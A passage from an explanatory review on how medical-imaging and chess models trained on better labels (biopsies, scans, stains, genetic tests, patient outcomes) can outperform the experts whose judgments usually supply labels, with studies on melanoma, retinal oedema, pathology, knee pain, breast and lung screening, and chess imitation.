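The vote matched the biopsy on 250 of the 384 test images, or 65.1%, so the network trained on votes did no better than the vote. That network's balance of errors was also nearly the same. It correctly identified 69.7% of melanomas and 59.1% of nevi, compared with 71.8% and 58.7% for the vote. The network trained on biopsies was almost nine points more accurate than the vote, so the photographs must contain information about melanoma that the vote did not capture.

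The table also reveals how far each network repeated the dermatologists' mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, a model and the vote agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

share of images both get wrong = (agreement − model's accuracy + vote's error rate) / 2

The network trained on votes and the vote itself were both wrong on (75.0 − 64.2 + 34.9) / 2, or about 23%, of all images. The vote was wrong on 34.9%, so the network repeated about two-thirds of the vote's errors. The network trained on biopsies repeated about 37% of them.

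A vote of 21 dermatologists should leave few independent errors for a network to average away. If each were right on 60% of images and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 83%. The majority was actually right on 65%, which suggests that the dermatologists shared most of the remaining errors. A network learns shared errors when it can predict them from the image.

A team that had only the votes would have rejected the better network, because it scored more than ten points lower when tested against them. The votes therefore limited both what a network could learn and what a test could show.

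The experiment by Hekler and colleagues shows that deep learning for skin cancer is sensitive to the errors that dermatologists share. Their conclusion that it is highly sensitive to label noise is too broad, because networks can read digits well after training on mostly random labels. The experiment was also small and used only one network design. Doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, so easy cases were probably rare, and Hekler and colleagues expect higher accuracy on a more ordinary mix of lesions.

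### Eye photographs labelled from a scan

Graders infer diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, from nearby deposits, whereas an OCT scan measures the thickness of the retina directly. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, used such measurements to label 6,039 ordinary photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. Two doctors measured the centre of each retina on the scan, and the label was "oedema" if it was at least 250 micrometres thick. The network never received the scans.

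Three retina specialists graded test photographs from the same hospital. EyePACS graders had graded a second set from the United States. For each comparison, Varadarajan and colleagues set the network's threshold so that its sensitivity roughly matched that of the human graders:

| Test photographs | Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,033 from Bangkok | Network | 85% | 80% |
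| 1,033 from Bangkok | Three retina specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% |
| 990 from the United States | Network | 57% | 91% |
| 990 from the United States | EyePACS graders | 55% | 79% |

In Bangkok, the scan confirmed 61% of the network's positive calls but only 36–38% of the specialists'. The network's lead in specificity was at least 30 percentage points in Bangkok but 12 in the United States. The American set used a different scanner and a cutoff of 300 micrometres on a related measure of thickness. Swelling was also less common there, affecting 7.8% of retinas compared with 27.2% in Bangkok.

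Many of the graders' false alarms come from their rule of thumb that deposits indicate swelling, when either can occur without the other. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with deposits had oedema on a scan, and another in which a third of eyes with oedema showed no deposits in the photograph. A network trained on graders' labels would learn to look for deposits, whereas one trained on thickness can use anything in the photograph that tends to accompany a thick retina.

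Varadarajan and colleagues retrained this network on photographs cropped to a circle around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The AUC was 0.75 when the circle's radius was a quarter of the optic disc's width, and above 0.85 when it was one disc width, close to the 0.89 for whole photographs. Most of the useful information therefore lies near the fovea, but it is still unclear which feature the network uses.

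The network outperformed human experts but not the test that supplied its labels. The comparison put the specialists at some disadvantage, because graders following screening guidelines look for deposits, while the reference standard measured thickness. The network still outperformed them when the researchers changed how close to the centre a deposit had to be to count.

Even with better labels, the network was unreliable in some countries. In *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema*, Liu, Ali and colleagues (2022) tested it on patients from screening programmes in three countries. Its AUC was 0.93 in Thailand, where its training photographs came from, but only 0.73 in Australia and 0.74 in India. They built a new version using more than 1.1 million images, nearly all from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where software rather than doctors labelled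 the scans.

The new version had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80% across the three countries, compared with 70% and 59% for expert graders. Its advantage varied by country. In Thailand, it detected every case, while the graders detected 77%. Its specificity there was 66%, compared with 78% for the graders, but this difference was not statistically significant.

A clinic that can afford a scanner can use the scan itself. HealthDay's *AI OCT based system noninferior for diabetic macular edema detection* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 276 patients with suspected oedema. An AI system that read OCT scans as a second screening step was no worse than standard practice by the trial's criterion, and could reduce unnecessary referrals.

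### Labels from antibody stains

Pathologists usually examine tissue coloured with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that show its general structure. A laboratory can also apply antibodies that attach to one protein and colour only the cells that contain it. This costs more, but it makes some cells much easier to find.

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes CAMELYON, a public collection of slides for training programs to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A tumour deposit can be as small as a single cell. When the annotators were unsure about an H&E slide, they checked the next slice of the same node, stained for cytokeratin, a protein in the tumour cells. They also used this stain to help outline the tumours.

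A 2016 competition used the first 399 slides. On the 129 test slides, the best program had an AUC of 0.994, while 11 pathologists working at roughly the pace of routine practice averaged 0.810. Much of that gap reflects time pressure, because another pathologist, who spent about 30 hours on the slides, reached 0.966. That pathologist still missed more than a quarter of the tumour deposits that the antibody stain revealed.

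The antibody-assisted labels were not perfect either. Litjens and colleagues reviewed the slides on which the best programs disagreed with the label, and corrected the labels of three of the 1,399 slides. This check would not find a tumour that both the annotators and the programs had missed. They note that pathologists can overlook small tumours even on antibody-stained slides.

An antibody stain can also supply labels in far more detail than a person could draw. Bulten, Bándi and colleagues (2019), in *Epithelium segmentation using deep learning in H&E-stained prostate specimens*, wanted a network to mark every patch of epithelium, the tissue that forms the prostate's glands and from which its cancers grow. In aggressive cancers the glands break up into scattered cells, which nobody could realistically outline by hand. The researchers obtained the labels in four steps:

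1. They scanned 102 H&E slides, washed out the dyes, restained the same tissue with antibodies that mark epithelium, and scanned it again.
2. A program picked out the antibody's colour. Three trained non-experts corrected its mistakes on parts of 25 slides, which changed the label of 2.3% of the tissue there.
3. A first network learned from these corrected areas to find epithelium on antibody-stained slides, then labelled all 62 slides in the training set.
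4. Software aligned each pair of scans, and a second network learned to predict those labels from the H&E image alone.

On test regions, the second network had an F1 score of 0.893, compared with 0.878 for a version trained on the program's uncorrected labels. The antibodies often coloured debris inside the glands as well as epithelium, and the network trained on uncorrected labels made more mistakes there.

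The second network avoided some of the first network's errors. The first network scored 0.352 in its worst test region, while the second never scored below 0.661. The first network did badly where the antibody stain was faint. Bulten and colleagues think the second network overcame many of these errors because it had more training slides. A faint antibody stain also leaves no trace on the H&E image, which probably helped by making those errors hard to predict. Debris, however, is visible on both images, so the second network could learn to mislabel it.

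The opposite problem arises when an antibody marks something that the ordinary image does not show. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing, and they often disagree about which cells are dividing. An antibody against the protein PHH3 makes these cells stand out. *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference* (2018) describes an early system that found dividing cells on PHH3-stained slides and transferred their positions to the matching H&E slides as labels. People still labelled that system's training examples, but on slides where the cells were easier to recognise.

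PHH3 also marks cells that have just begun to divide and still look ordinary under H&E. The organisers of a 2022 competition left these cells unlabelled because nobody could identify them on the H&E images, according to *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023). *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), which describes the 2025 edition, calls this an "information mismatch" between the two images. Had the organisers labelled these cells, models would have been penalised for missing something their input did not show. Leaving them out made the labels match the H&E images better, but it also meant that some dividing cells went unrecorded.

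### Genetic results predicted from ordinary slides

Some labels come from tests of a tumour's DNA. Roughly 15% of stomach and bowel cancers have microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. These cancers respond unusually well to immunotherapy, but many hospitals do not test every patient for the instability.

In *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer*, Kather, Pearson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the result of a microsatellite instability test from H&E slides. They divided each tumour into small square tiles and labelled every tile with the patient's test result. On held-out patients, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on cancer type and how the laboratory had preserved the tissue. It was 0.84 on 378 bowel cancer patients from a separate German study.

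On 185 Japanese patients with stomach cancer, the AUC was only 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.52 (barely above chance) to 0.82. About 80% of the stomach cancer patients used to develop that network were not Asian, and stomach cancer often looks different in Asian patients. Kather and colleagues showed that an ordinary slide contains some information about a tumour's DNA, but they did not compare the networks with pathologists, so their results do not show that a model beat experts.

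Newer models are more accurate. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which models detected microsatellite instability with a pooled sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 86%. If 15% of tumours have the instability, about 53% of the tumours such a model flags would have it, and about 98% of those it clears would not. The model would therefore be more useful for deciding which patients can skip the laboratory test than for replacing the test.

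Kanani, Salot and Nagda (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology*, found a median AUC of 0.895 across 51 studies, though individual results ranged from 0.649 to 0.990. (Their stated search period runs to December 2026, five months after the review appeared, so its counts need some caution.)

Other mutations are harder to predict. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* considers predictions of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA mutations still too poor for clinical use, but those of BRAF mutations good enough. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* is less encouraging about BRAF, citing a model with an AUC of 0.93 for microsatellite instability on outside data but only 0.78 for BRAF mutations. An accurate genetic label helps little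 if the mutation hardly changes how the tissue looks.

Doctors test lung tumours for mutations in the gene EGFR to decide which drug to try first. Full DNA sequencing takes two to three weeks, so many hospitals also run a rapid test. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rapid test found only 91.8% of the mutations that sequencing found. Using the rapid test to label the training slides would have marked about one mutated tumour in twelve as unmutated.

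Campanella and colleagues therefore trained their model on 5,174 slides with labels from sequencing. Its AUC was 0.847 on other slides from the same hospital, 0.870 on slides from elsewhere, and 0.890 in a trial in which the model assessed new patients without influencing their care. That trial included only samples from the original lung tumour. The AUC had been about 0.75 on samples from places where the cancer had spread.

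The researchers propose using the model to screen patients before the rapid test. A very low score would count as negative and a very high one as positive, and only patients with scores in between would need the rapid test. This could avoid up to 43% of rapid tests with about the same reliability, and would save scarce biopsy tissue for sequencing.

A high AUC alone would not justify basing treatment on the model's predictions. In *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset*, Pao, Biggs and colleagues (2023) also reported an AUC of 0.870, in a group where 15% of tumours had the mutation. When their model predicted no mutation, it was right 95.4% of the time, but only 41% of the tumours it flagged had the mutation.

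### What the better test leaves out

Doctors often reserve the better test for patients they already suspect of having the disease, which affects both the training labels and the results. Varadarajan and colleagues' Bangkok patients had come to a specialist retina clinic, and 27.2% had oedema at the centre of the retina, compared with 3–5% in three of the four groups that Liu and colleagues studied. If the original network kept its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80% where 4% of eyes had oedema, only about 15% of its positive predictions would be correct, compared with 61% in the clinic.

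A precise measurement may also capture less than doctors need to know. Varadarajan and colleagues' labels cover only swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with swelling elsewhere may also need to see a specialist, but the network is not trained to detect it. The thickness limit is a convention, and an eye just below it differs little from one just above. These borderline eyes made up a larger share of the network's errors than of the specialists'.

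A network's apparent errors may contain useful information. Kather and colleagues studied German bowel cancer patients whose laboratory tests had found no microsatellite instability. Patients whose slides the network classified as unstable died at a rate about 65% higher than the others, though the confidence interval ran from no difference to 2.7 times the rate. After adjustment for other factors, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

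The network was wrong about these patients according to the laboratory's label. Kather and colleagues suggest that clinical trials could test whether these patients respond to immunotherapy, as patients with confirmed instability do. If they do, the network will have detected something relevant to treatment that the laboratory test missed.

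## What changes when the patient's outcome supplies the labels?

A scan or laboratory test describes a patient's condition at about the time of the image. Doctors often want to know something that only later events can show, such as whether a cancer will appear, or something that only the patient can report, such as how much a knee hurts. An outcome label records that event or report, as a game's final score records who won. Researchers attach the label to the original image and train a model to predict the label from the image.

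Outcome labels are noisy because two people with identical X-rays may feel different amounts of pain. But a network can average over noise that it cannot predict from the image, and the pain a patient reports does not depend on what a radiologist tends to miss.

### Knee pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses damage inside it. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the patients' own pain scores to test which explanation was right.

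The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each observation was one knee at one visit, with a questionnaire pain score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). They trained the network on 25,049 observations and tested it on 11,320 from other patients.

Radiologists still supplied some of the training labels. To steer the network towards medically meaningful features, Pierson and colleagues also had it predict 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade:

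loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

The number λ sets how much those features count. The researchers chose λ and the network's other settings by how well the network predicted pain. The finished network takes only the X-ray as input.

The researchers first used the training data to convert each of the radiologists' five grades into a pain prediction, because the grades were not meant to measure pain. They then compared Black patients with other patients of equal severity, measuring severity by the grade in one analysis and by the network's score in another.

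| | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in pain that remains (10.6 points before adjustment) | 9.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of the racial gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Share of the income gap accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Share of the education gap accounted for | 8% | 30% |
| Share of all variance in pain explained | 10% | 16% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the racial gap, 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network, do not overlap.

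The network's continuous score outperformed the radiologists' five-step grade even without its finer scale. When Pierson and colleagues sorted the scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, the groups still explained 15% of the variance and narrowed the racial gap 4.5 times as much as the grade did. The groups matched the radiologists' grade for only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking the knees differently from the radiologists.

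The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise Black or poorer patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. A one-point difference in its score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, and adjusting for race, income and education lowered this only to 0.83. In a separate analysis, adjusting for age, body mass index, recruitment site, past knee surgery and several other factors lowered it to 0.77. The researchers also tested the network on each of the five recruitment sites in turn after training it on the other four. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain at the site left out of training, compared with 7% for the grade.

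The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. Pierson and colleagues retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients narrowed the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while the others narrowed it 4.9 times as much on average. Learning from pain therefore improved on the grade even without Black patients in the training set, but about half the benefit depended on including them.

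The results suggest that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, and that this information accounts for a good part of the racial gap. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, went further in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), summing up the result as "The pain is in the knee". That is too strong, because more than half of the racial gap remained after adjustment for the network's score, and 84% of the variance in pain was unexplained. Nobody knows which features the network uses, and a feature can predict pain without causing it.

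The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, but it did not surpass the patients, who supplied its main labels by reporting their own pain.

### Mammograms labelled by later diagnoses

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) described a Google model trained to predict whether a biopsy would confirm breast cancer in the years after a mammogram. For British women the window was 39 months, long enough to include their next routine screening three years later. Cancers that had gone unnoticed on the original mammogram could therefore still be labeled positive, whereas a panel rereading the images might have missed some of them.

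On British mammograms, the model's sensitivity was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the first radiologist to read each one, and its specificity was 1.2 points higher. On American mammograms, the differences were 9.4 and 5.7 points. In a separate test, the model's AUC was 0.115 higher than the average AUC of six American radiologists.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated version on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Within 39 months, 2,001 of them were diagnosed with cancer. The initial screening caught 876 of these cancers, 336 were interval cancers (found between screenings), and 789 were found at the next screening.

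The AI flagged 54.1% of all these cancers, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because screening had missed more than half of the cancers. The AI flagged about a quarter of those missed cancers (about 282), which nobody diagnosed until later. It missed about 76 of the cancers that the readers had caught.

The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, so part of its lead in sensitivity came from a lower threshold. But among women attending for the first time, the AI recalled 7.1% for further tests, while the first reader recalled 11.8%, and the AI found at least about as many cancers. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which this AI cannot do, but they lose that advantage at a first screening because there are no earlier mammograms.

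The AI can predict a woman's outcome correctly and still mark the wrong location. For the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%. Some of its early detections may have been luck, or a response to general signs of risk elsewhere in the breast.

British screening has two people read each mammogram, and a pair or panel then arbitrates some or all of the cases that either reader wants to recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with the same AI and had 22 specialists arbitrate, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. These are the shares of cancers recalled, first by either reader and then after arbitration:

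| When the cancer came to light | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI's advantage on later cancers almost disappeared once people made the final decision. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for cancers that were found later. They had reason to be sceptical, because they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 healthy women, and it had marked the wrong spot in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was recorded. In another 24 of those cancers, the AI had marked only the correct spot, and the arbitrators still overruled it. A model that learns from outcomes may detect signs that its supervisors cannot see, and supervisors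 who check its advice by looking at the same image will tend to reject those detections.

### Lung scans

Older formulas for lung cancer risk need a radiologist to find and describe a nodule first, and radiologists differ in how they do this (Li et al., 2025, *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*). In *Sybil* (2023), Peter Mikhael and colleagues describe a model they built without that step. Sybil predicts the risk of a lung cancer diagnosis in each of the next six years from one low-dose chest CT scan.

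Its training scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study that recorded which participants later developed cancer. Two chest radiologists also drew boxes around suspicious lesions on scans from people who developed cancer within a year. They could consult clinical data, so their boxes were better informed than an ordinary reading.

For cancer within one year, Sybil's AUC was 0.92 on 6,282 held-out scans from the trial, 0.86 on 8,821 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 on 12,280 scans from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan (scan counts from Physician's Weekly, 2023). The Taiwanese scans were a harder test because everyone in the training data had smoked, whereas Taiwan also screens people who never have, as Mikhael told MIT News. Over six years, the c-index was between 0.75 and 0.81. These figures do not compare Sybil with radiologists.

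*Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* later tested Sybil on 6,127 people in one American health system's screening programme. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.89 for both sexes. Its six-year AUC was lower for men (0.79) than for women (0.87), even though most of its training patients were men.

Sybil did much worse on hospital patients who already had a persistent nodule. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a one-year AUC of 0.666. The contrast dye injected into many of these patients, which Sybil's training scans lacked, probably explains little of the drop, because the AUC was only 0.678 among those who had not received it. A likelier reason is that all of these patients had a nodule, so Sybil could not use the presence of one to tell who was at higher risk. Sybil's scores also change with how the scanner's software builds the image, according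 to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The best test in practice so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

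A commercial AI scored each mammogram in the first group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
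| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% difference in interval cancers was not, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and the trial showed this.

MASAI shows that radiologists using this AI can do as well as or better than two radiologists without it, with less work. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial does not show that AI alone outperforms radiologists. It also did not compare outcome labels with any other kind.

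### When only suspicious cases get a label

A woman usually has a biopsy only if someone finds her mammogram suspicious. If a hospital's biopsy records are the only source of labels, every cancer that the radiologists missed is labeled healthy in the training set. The labels look objective but repeat the radiologists' mistakes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

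If Kelly and colleagues had counted only the 876 cancers found at the original screening, they would have left out 56% of the cancers in their data and labeled those women healthy. The AI's sensitivity would have been 91.3%, while the readers' joint decision would have scored 100% by definition. The AI would have looked worse than the readers, even though it outperformed them over the longer follow-up, and its 282 early detections would have counted as false alarms.

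The remedy is to follow every patient, including those nobody suspected of having the disease at the start. This takes years and requires complete records. Kelly and colleagues found that the screening services' databases contained too few interval cancers, and had to add cases to match national figures. They also excluded women who had no later screening to confirm that they were healthy, and acknowledge that this may have removed some who struggle to attend.

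Following everyone still leaves some bias in favour of the human readers. A slow-growing cancer that the first reader spotted is recorded as a cancer, while a similar one that only the AI would have flagged may stay undiagnosed for the whole 39 months and be counted as a false positive for the AI.

Where nobody can follow the untested patients, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using differences between decision-makers. Suppose one radiologist recalls 8% of women and another recalls 4%, and each mammogram goes to one of them at random. All the women the first radiologist recalled have test results, so a model can select half of them to match the stricter radiologist's 4% recall rate, and researchers can compare how many cancers each catches. The method needs something close to random assignment. It can show that a model would make better use of a given number of recalls, but not that it would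 find a cancer that every radiologist missed.

With long follow-up, some labels describe cancers that the image may not show. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see nothing abnormal on 68.9% of them, even in retrospect. Some of those tumours had probably not yet formed or were too small to see, so no model could be trained to find them. Others may have left traces that radiologists do not recognise, and radiologists cannot distinguish these two groups by reviewing the images.

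*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found a similar contrast with a different AI in Norway. The 3% of mammograms that the AI scored highest included 81.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 19.0% of interval cancers.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A patient who recovers may have been in little danger, or in great danger and well treated. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program from the 1990s that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia and predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients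 the care that had lowered their death rate.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that untreated pneumonia kills 30% of patients with a warning sign and 10% of those without it, and that intensive care cuts the death rate among patients with the sign to 5%. If everyone with the sign gets intensive care, the records will show 5% deaths with the sign and 10% without. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for patients with the sign, with more confidence as the data set grows.

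The same distortion can affect pain scores. Pierson and colleagues found that Black and poorer patients were about twice as likely as others to be taking opioids. If the drugs relieved pain, some badly damaged knees would have had labels that made them look healthier, making the network's task harder.

One remedy is to predict the outcome under a specified treatment instead of under the care the patient actually got. This requires a record of each patient's treatment and of everything that led the doctor to choose it. Even a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient "looks ill" can bias the estimate.

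Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. Esteva and colleagues trained their prostate cancer model on data from such trials. However, few trials have both stored images and a decade of follow-up, and patients who join trials often differ from those who don't. For pain and other symptoms, researchers can sometimes record the label before treatment begins, if they reach the patients in time.

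### Cancers that would never have caused harm

One harm of screening is overdiagnosis, or "diagnosing cancers that would never have gone on to cause any problems", as a comment in FE News on McKinney and colleagues' study puts it. A patient with such a cancer may undergo surgery and radiotherapy without benefit, but the biopsy label is still "cancer", so a model that flags it is counted as correct.

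*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that biopsy labels cannot solve this. These labels are still partly an annotator's opinion, because a pathologist decides what counts as cancer from how the cells look, and pathologists disagree most about early lesions. The slide may not show whether the lesion would ever have harmed the patient. A model trained on these diagnoses could reproduce them faster and more consistently, and so add to overdiagnosis while its measured accuracy rose.

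The MASAI results can illustrate the difficulty. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers (those found between screenings) in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial defined sensitivity as the share of all these cancers that screening found. If the AI group had found the 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%, well above the other group's 73.8%.

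Most of the gain in sensitivity thus came from cancers that would not otherwise have surfaced within about two years. Many may be dangerous cancers found early, which is the purpose of screening. Some may be harmless, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is mildly reassuring because in-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

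Kelly and colleagues also compared results by type of cancer. Their AI led the first reader by 11 percentage points for higher-risk cancers and 5 points for lower-risk ones. But the higher-risk group included every invasive cancer, even small and slow-growing ones, so the comparison cannot rule out overdiagnosis.

Interval cancers are a better target than all cancers, because most of them come to light through symptoms and few can be harmless. Deaths or advanced cancers are better still. These outcomes are rare, so they need very large groups and long follow-up. Even MASAI, with over 100,000 women, could not settle whether interval cancers had fallen. (The study of prostate cancer deaths in Graz was short of cases for the same reason.)

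Adamson and Welch propose a quicker step, which requires several pathologists to judge each training slide. The model would learn a middle category for lesions on which the pathologists disagree, and doctors could consider monitoring these lesions instead of treating them immediately. The model's output would better reflect uncertainty, but it still would not show which of the uncertain lesions are harmless.

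### When a convenient measure replaces the outcome

The outcome that matters is often hard to measure, while a related one is already in a database. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

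Sick people cost more on average, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

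The program did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Checking those predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem, which was the use of cost as the label. More data would have improved the cost predictions, but the program would still have selected patients just as unfairly.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's developer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The remedy requires measuring health directly and comparing those measurements with the proxy separately for each group of patients. A count of diagnosed illnesses is also imperfect,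 because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

Two of these researchers, Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the knee study, which trained its model on the outcome that mattered, the patient's pain, instead of the convenient label, the radiologist's grade.

Developers may have to use a proxy because the outcome takes too long to arrive. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had no cancer outcomes yet to check it against. After about two weeks, they found that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, more than twice the first readers' rates, so they raised the threshold.

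They had set the original threshold on mammograms from around 2016, and the services had since changed some of their machines. In the earlier test, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. The problem was quickly visible in the recall rate, but that rate could not show whether the AI was recalling the right women. The last women in the London study had their mammograms in February 2024, so the 39-month follow-up will not be complete until May 2027.

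## Can a model that imitates human games beat the humans?

A program can learn chess by predicting the next move in records of human games. The labels are the moves people played, and many are wrong because amateurs often play badly. But the program's own game results show how well it plays, so chess is a clear test of whether a model can surpass the people who supplied its labels.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this test with games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess gives each player a Glicko-2 rating, computed from game results. The mean rating is 1525, and only 5% of players are below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). On such scales, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them.

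Zhang and colleagues trained several transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 50 million parameters each. One network trained only on chess games between players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The networks read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. They lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

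Each network played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rated by the researchers at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. When they nearly always chose the move they gave the highest probability, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though one passage of the paper puts the first at about 1450. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. The other two surpassed theirs only when they favoured their most probable moves this strongly, not when they varied their moves as people do.

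### Why the likeliest move can be better

A network of this kind gives every possible move a probability. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how the program turns these probabilities into a choice:

chance of playing move *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all moves)

At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move with the probability it predicts for a human player. As the temperature approaches 0, it gets closer to always playing the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.001.

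At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator provably cannot beat the best of its sources if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. The imitator's choices are then an even mixture of the players' choices, so its average result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's.

Suppose a position has three candidate moves. Move A wins 60% of the time, while B and C are blunders that win 20%. Two players each find A 40% of the time. Otherwise the first plays B and the second plays C, so each wins 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36% of the time. A program that learned from both would give A a probability of 40% and B and C 30% each. The last column of the table shows what happens if both players play B whenever they miss A.

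| Temperature | Chance of playing A | Wins, different blunders | Wins, same blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 39% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 56% | 21% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 60% | 20% |

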